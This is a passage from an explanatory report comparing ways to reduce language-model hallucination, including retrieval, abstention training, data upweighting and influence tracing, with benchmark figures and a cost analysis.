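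Fan and colleagues studied when models guess without search by asking 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models tended to decline questions about the invented works and make up answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which gives a guess a chance of being right. Search could find many of the obscure works, but a model that decides for itself when to search might not do so if it already has a plausible guess.

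### Different wording, different documents

Two people who ask the same question in different words may get different documents, and therefore different errors. "Who supervised her doctorate?" and "Who was her PhD adviser?" have slightly different embeddings. If the system inserts only the top three passages, a small change in the scores can push the passage with the answer into fourth place.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied how much a model's answers depend on the form of the prompt. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and varied the prompts, for instance by shuffling the options. On Med-HALT, a medical test, accuracy hardly changed between prompt versions, but the answers to individual questions did. GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 29% on average, yet it changed its answer to 52% of the questions at least once.

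That 52% partly depends on how many versions the researchers tried, since a single different answer is enough to count a question as changeable. Their other measure is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a question get the same answer. They call an answer consistent if this probability is at least 0.8. With ten versions, at least nine of them must get the same answer.

Retrieval lowered the overall error rate in the experiments but made answers less consistent, because the search results also depended on the prompt. A developer who compared only average accuracy would miss this inconsistency.

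Inconsistent errors are easier to catch than consistent ones, because a system can decline to answer when its answers to different wordings of a question disagree. Ganesh and colleagues found that existing hallucination detectors mostly detect inconsistency, so these detectors could easily miss an error if every wording led the system to retrieve the same wrong page.

### Checking citations over three turns

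HalluHard tests whether a model's sources support its claims. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations per subject and sampled five claims from every response. Their fact-checking program then opened the cited source, including PDFs, and checked whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but stated that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers to the benchmark's questions should not change over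 time.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the program checked them for packages and functions that do not exist. The programming figures are the percentage of whole responses with at least one such error.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025, and the researchers ran GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode.

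| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search cut the average rate by half for Claude and by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 11 points lower than GPT-5's, and adding search lowered it by somewhat more than that. The two increases in the table, for GPT-5.2 on law and Claude on programming, are small enough to be due to chance.

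These rates overstate how often the models were wrong about the world. A true claim with an invented citation counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to cite from memory. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better citations rather than truer claims. For research papers, the paper also reports how often the citation itself was wrong. Subtracting this from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

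| Research papers | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented source | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Correct source, unsupported claim | 47.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 22.6 |

Search removed most of the bad citations for both models. But GPT-5.2 attached unsupported claims to real sources as often as before, while Claude did so half as often. This error is harder to notice because the link works and the title looks right.

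Fan and colleagues offer two partial explanations. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources it could read in full.

The checking program makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source was correct and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about support on 92.5% of the claims. The program reads at most about 1,500 words of evidence per claim, so it could miss support elsewhere in a long paper.

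Measured hallucination rates depend as much on the questions as on the model. In a chart from OpenAI, its best GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of about 1% or less on long answers with browsing on. Those tests cover well-documented topics, and Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5 models can get close to 1% on one of the tests even without browsing. By contrast, half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

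Errors can also persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared in later ones, and hallucination generally became more common with each turn. The model's input includes its earlier answers, so a false citation from the first turn remains there alongside new search results. In programming conversations, the hallucination rate fell with each turn, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

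### Legal research

Lawyers were early users of retrieval, and the companies that sell them research tools promoted it as a solution to invented cases. Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from a 2025 study of such tools by Magesh and colleagues. These questions include bar exam problems and questions about changes in the law.

On these questions, search lowered Claude's rate from 45% to 33% but did not change GPT-5.2's. Reasoning had a larger effect. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46% with reasoning off and 26% at the highest setting, though the rate was slightly lower at the low setting than at the medium one. Bar exam problems require a lawyer to apply a familiar rule to new facts, so finding more documents may not be the main difficulty.

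HalluHard tests general-purpose models rather than specialised legal products, which search curated collections of cases and could do better or worse. About a third of the sampled legal claims from both models failed the check even with search turned on, so a lawyer would still have to open the cited cases.

### Answering from long documents

A researcher can measure how well models read by skipping the search and supplying the documents. Roig (2026), of Kamiwaza AI, did this with 35 open-weight models in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Because the database holds every correct answer, a program can grade the responses without a language model as judge.

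Some questions are traps that ask about someone or something missing from all the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the percentage of trap questions to which the model gives a made-up answer.

With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), only seven of the 35 models kept this rate below 10%. Five of 26 did at 128,000 tokens, and none of 11 did at 200,000. Even at the shortest length, the median model made up answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. These are best-case figures, because Roig tried each model at four temperatures (settings that control how randomly it picks tokens) and reported the lowest rate.

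| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.5% | 30.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |
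| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |

The result at 200,000 tokens is less striking than it sounds, because only two of the seven models that did well at 32,000 tokens were tested at that length, and one of them, Qwen3 Next, missed the 10% mark by a fraction of a point. GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, was not tested at 200,000. The collapse of GLM 4.6 is more worrying, since it had looked dependable at 32,000 tokens.

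Models that were good at finding facts still invented them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document, but it made up answers to about half of the trap questions, which were unanswerable. A developer who tests a retrieval system only on answerable questions would not discover this problem.

Inserting more documents makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but most models fabricate more when the input is longer. Better ranking helps with both problems because the system can insert fewer passages and still include the right one.

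Newer models probably do better. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) reports results for 204 questions about a figure that does not appear in a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided making up evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Leading models still vary widely, though this test differs too much from Roig's to compare the results directly.

### Does resistance to fabrication come from training?

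Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication is "largely a training-time property" and does not simply emerge as models get bigger. Roig's reason is that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. GLM models did well, while the Llama 3 models did badly at every size.

The rate of made-up answers also varies within model families. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 made up answers more than ten times as often as GLM 4.5. The rates for Qwen models ranged from 7% to 57%. Llama 3.1 405B had a much lower rate than either of the smaller Llama 3.1 models, so size may matter as well.

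Comparisons between versions of the same model support Roig's conclusion better. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 have the same size and architecture, but the rate fell from 26.5% in V3 to 6.4% in V3.1. The July 2025 update of Qwen3 4B cut its rate from 57% to 25%. Further training is the obvious explanation, but not the only possible one. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 14.4% on another set of servers, and Roig attributes the difference to different versions of the software that runs the model.

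However, training alone does not determine a model's fabrication rate. GLM 4.6's rate rose tenfold when its context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, although its parameters stayed the same. Instructions can matter just as much. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, asked 16 models to extract details that were missing from web pages. Each page included a decoy, such as an old price in place of the current one. The models made up 70.7% of the missing details, but 20.2% when the prompt told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess.

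All 16 models improved with the instruction, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 inventions on 36 pages to six. The test is small, with one run per model, and the counts without the instruction may be higher partly because some models treated every field as required. Even with the instruction, the models differed greatly. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented one detail on 36 pages and Solar Pro 4 invented 19. Training could explain much of that difference.

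Even if Roig is right, the result gives little support for reducing hallucination by changing how often facts appear in the training data. The people and companies in Roig's documents are invented, so no model could have learned about them in pretraining, however often real facts were repeated. To do well on the trap questions, a model has to detect that the documents lack the answer and report this, which is behavior that abstention training targets.

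## Comparing cost, interpretability and what is given up

A developer choosing between these methods needs to consider their cost and side effects as well as how many false answers each one removes. Some methods cost money once, during training, while others add to the cost of every answer. Most also remove some correct information along with the false.

| Method | When the cost falls | What the developer pays for | What people can inspect | Best measured effect | Loss |
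|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating chosen examples | Training | Longer training | The repeated examples | About 40% fewer false statements, T5-Small (Miao and Kearns) | Later gains in accuracy; possible bias towards repeated facts |
| Making fact frequencies more equal | Pretraining | Selecting text by training loss | The facts kept and dropped | 1.3 times as many facts memorized, small GPT-2; no fabrication score (Ye and colleagues) | The dropped facts |
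| Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning | Once per base model | Quizzing the model and rewriting answers | Each deleted claim and the quiz answers behind it | Supported share of biography claims 56%, against 36% with ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen 3 4B (Becker and colleagues) | Half of the supported claims |
| Abstention training | Training | Generating and grading answers | The rewards, but not the reason for one refusal | Wrong answers down from 53.1% to 20.5% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B from memory (Wei and colleagues) | One right answer per 100 questions here, many more in some other tests |
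| Probes with corrections | Training and every answer | Labels, then monitoring and extra drafts | A score for each claim | 58% fewer false claims, Gemma-3-12B (Prasad and colleagues) | Two points on MMLU; speed |
| Steering | Mostly every answer | Pairs of true and false answers, then a little computation | The direction and its strength | Truthful answers up from 45.5% to 62.4% on TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B (Weng and colleagues) | Skill at other tasks, if nothing limits the steering |
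| Retrieval | Every answer | Searches and longer inputs | The pages and citations | Claims failing a citation check down from 60.0% to 30.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 (Fan and colleagues) | Speed |

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

The table's figures of 40% fewer false statements and 58% fewer false claims come from different measurements. Before training, a model might get 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong. If training makes it decline 30 of the questions it used to get wrong and 10 it used to get right, it will give 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Wrong answers will have fallen by 60% as a share of all questions, from 50% to 20%, but by only a third as a share of questions attempted, from 50% to 33%.

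The choice of questions can matter even more. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark covering 14 models, reports that 3% of GPT-4's claims were false when it summarised documents, 13% when it wrote biographies and 86% on one set of yes-or-no questions. A method tested on summaries could look much better than one tested on biographies only because summaries are easier.

A method may also work on only one kind of error. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge from errors it makes because it lacks that knowledge. Steering reduced only the first kind, so its gain on TruthfulQA may not carry over to questions about obscure facts.

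### Paying once or paying at every answer

Becker and colleagues report API fees for Recall Rewrite of about $12,700 for a million examples. Writing the quiz questions accounted for 63% of the fees and judging the base model's answers for another 25%, so a cheaper way to quiz the model would save the most.

For a million examples, the base model also has to write roughly 115 million short quiz answers. Suppose that this costs $2,300, for a total of $15,000, and that retrieval adds half a cent to every answer. Both of these prices are hypothetical. If F is the one-off bill and c is the retrieval charge per answer, the two methods have cost the same after

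N = F / c = 15,000 / 0.005 = 3 million answers

A public chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a day reaches that point in a month. A law firm's internal tool that gives 500 a day would need more than 16 years. The firm would replace the model long before then and have to pay for the rewriting again, because a new base model has learned different facts.

This calculation treats the two methods as equally useful. Suppose instead that rewriting prevents 10 false answers per hundred and retrieval prevents 25. Retrieval then costs 2 cents per false answer prevented, and rewriting only becomes that cheap after 7.5 million answers. Even a very busy service might prefer retrieval, because for 50 cents per hundred answers it would prevent 15 more false ones than rewriting, at about 3.3 cents each. A medical service would probably think that worth paying, but a free quiz app might not.

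Retrieval also slows responses, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists delay and added complexity among the obstacles to its real-time use.

Selective upweighting takes little work but more computation, since including ten copies of 5% of the examples makes a pass through the data about 1.5 times as long. Miao and Kearns estimate that using 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training can reduce hallucination by up to 38%, and that using 2.5 times as much can reduce it by up to 62%. Upweighting also gives up some accuracy. A simple before-and-after comparison misses this loss because accuracy holds steady after upweighting, but without it, accuracy would have kept improving slowly while hallucination stayed high. Miao and Kearns add that too much repetition could make a model worse at learning rules, such as how to add numbers or count letters.

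Developers can sometimes reduce the compute used in training, or do a computation once in training instead of at every answer. According to *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), R-Tuning changes all 12.3 billion parameters of Gemma-3-12B, whereas soft prompts, which are short sequences of learned numbers added to the input, leave the model unchanged. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes how to train the effect of steering into a model's parameters, so that the model doesn't have to be steered at each answer. It reports about 30 times the compute efficiency of LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute.

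### Two senses of "interpretable"

Miao and Kearns call training data an interpretable lever, and that description fits how the method works in general. In their bigram models, anyone can follow how an extra copy of a statement changes the counts and therefore the probabilities. A developer can also read the repeated examples before training starts. Recall Rewrite leaves an even better record, because each deleted claim comes with the ten quiz answers that led to its deletion. By contrast, a person can test a steering direction but can't read it, because it is a list of thousands of numbers.

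The general account is less certain for neural networks, since late upweighting helped the T5 models but harmed the GPT-2 models. Miao and Kearns suggest that this is because the two designs have different attention mechanisms, but they did not test this.

The monofact rate gives a rough idea of how many false answers to expect, but it cannot explain a particular one, such as why a chatbot said that a chemist born in 1871 was born in 1874. The list of repeated examples is unlikely to explain it either, since Miao and Kearns picked them at random.

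With retrieval, a user can check a date in the model's answer by opening the cited page, although the model may cite a real page that doesn't support its claim. A probe can flag the date as suspicious but doesn't show where it came from. Training data can offer an explanation comparable to retrieval's only if someone finds the text the answer came from.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

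Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its answer. It works as follows:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
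4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer.

The search is fast because an index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the tool can look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the index covers 3.2 billion documents. A trace takes 4.46 seconds on average on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of solid-state storage. A company could easily afford this, but outsiders can't trace a model whose training data is secret.

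Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer or supports it. In their evaluation, GPT-4o rated the top document relevant for 63% of answers. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace was ineffective on passages of code longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed.

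Influence functions are meant to identify causes. They estimate how a model's output would change if developers retrained it without a particular example:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(example)

where

- g is the gradient for a piece of text, a list of numbers showing how the model's loss on that text changes with each parameter
- H describes how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move.

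A large positive score means training on the example should have made the answer more likely. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these approximations on facts whose sources they controlled. They trained one small model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mention only one part, unless that name was very common. The facts that only the first model learned must have depended on the missing sentences. For these facts, at most 35% of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores mentioned both parts. For models trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did, and one approximation mostly picked out sentences that mentioned only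 one part.

Some facts may not have a single source in the training data. The model trained on the full Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that appeared often enough to count. The model trained without the sentences stating those facts failed on only 261 of them and still got about 60% right. The test was multiple-choice, so knowing which answers are common would help, and the filter may have missed some wordings. But a developer can't assume that deleting every sentence that seems to state a fact will keep the model from learning it.

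Influence functions also need far more computing resources than text matching. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments would take 730 GPU hours, even though their models were small and they scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the gradient for each question takes as much memory as the model itself. At two bytes per number, that is 70 gigabytes per question for a model with 35 billion parameters.

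Results on larger models are discouraging too. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model, but ordinary keyword search was still better at finding documents that stated those facts. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. For an earlier paper, *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022), researchers planted errors in the fine-tuning data, such as replacing England with China, which made results easier to grade because they knew which examples caused the errors.

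### What tracing finds behind false answers

*HALoGEN* looked for the origins of real fabrications and found three patterns. Many invented software packages had a source in existing text. Of the 73 package names that OLMo made up, 28 appeared in its training data. Meta has not disclosed the training data for Llama-3-70B, so the paper searched C4, a public collection of web text, and found 21 of that model's 29 invented names there. Some were names of private files within a project, and others were old packages that had gone out of use. A developer could remove or label such text.

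When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was often in C4, but finding it there doesn't explain the mistake. When models invented meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so there was no obvious text to correct.

Before training, data is easier to inspect than activations, but afterwards it often doesn't show why a model gave a false answer. Retrieval gives users more to check a single answer against, at least when the system can find a relevant page.

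### Using two methods on the same model

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, which examined how best to give a trained model new knowledge from a body of text. Becker and colleagues cite it to support using retrieval instead of supervised fine-tuning to supply new facts.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports poor results for both fine-tuning and abstention training. Fine-tuning on facts lowered accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%. A Gemma model trained to abstain with R-Tuning had an abstention precision of 56.7%, so more than four in ten of its refusals were mistaken.

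Wei and colleagues' experiments come closest to showing whether the gains from retrieval and TruthRL add up, because they tested each model with retrieved documents, with TruthRL, with both and with neither. The table gives net scores, calculated from their results as right minus wrong answers per hundred questions.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −21.0 | −38.7 |
| Documents only | −16.4 | −7.9 |
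| TruthRL only | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| Both | 25.6 | 23.0 |

Each model did best with both methods. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains for Llama (46.6 versus 36.1 points) but smaller for Qwen (61.7 versus 75.2 points). Some overlap is likely, because abstention can't remove an error that a document has already corrected.

Other combinations have helped less. Miao and Kearns repeated examples in both the first and last stages of training and found no improvement in any of their four models, even though each had benefited from repetition at one of those stages. Their results do not show whether upweighting would add anything to abstention training or retrieval.

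Changes to training data can also support retrieval. Thulke and others (2025), cited by Becker and colleagues, removed training examples whose answers did not match the supplied documents, and the resulting model was more faithful to the documents it retrieved. For a system that uses retrieval, this seems a more promising use of training data than repeating facts the system could look up.

### What users lose when a model declines

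A refusal does the user no harm if the answer would have been false, but it can do a lot of harm if the model knew the answer. Becker and colleagues measured both cases with UnknownBench, in which half of the questions have no answer. On the part where invented words replace real nouns, the Recall Rewrite model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Their figures imply that it declined about 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning.

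A model can refuse more questions without giving fewer correct answers. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* reports a test in which a model answered questions about pictures of food. Supervised fine-tuning cut made-up answers to unfamiliar questions from 72% to 35%, but raised refusals of familiar ones from 14% to 24%. Accuracy on the familiar questions that the model attempted rose from 77% to 87%. It therefore got about 66% of all familiar questions right both before and after, which means the additional refusals replaced wrong answers.

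Even a justified refusal can annoy people. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with AI responses. The system declined zero, two or four questions, depending on the group. Half of the other responses were true and half were false. When participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, they rated true answers highest and refusals lowest. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

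Giving a reason for a refusal, such as "I found conflicting information", helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, it raised participants' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Participants also did not trust the remaining answers more when the system sometimes declined to answer.

These ratings matter for training as well as sales. Developers often use human preferences as rewards in reinforcement learning, which Nahar and colleagues warn could teach a model to guess. A developer could pay for abstention training and then partly undo it by training on users' ratings.

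Somewhat reassuringly for developers, participants in the same experiment had about the same overall opinion of the system whether or not it declined questions. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who preferred the system that always answered. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so giving them the system they prefer would expose them to more errors they would miss.

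The experiment probably understates the value of refusals in serious use, because participants faced no consequences for a false answer. A patient who might act on a wrong dose could value refusals more. However, the system declined at most 22% of the questions, while the Recall Rewrite model declined half of the requested biographies. Users might well give up on a model that refuses that often, even if the refusals are justified.
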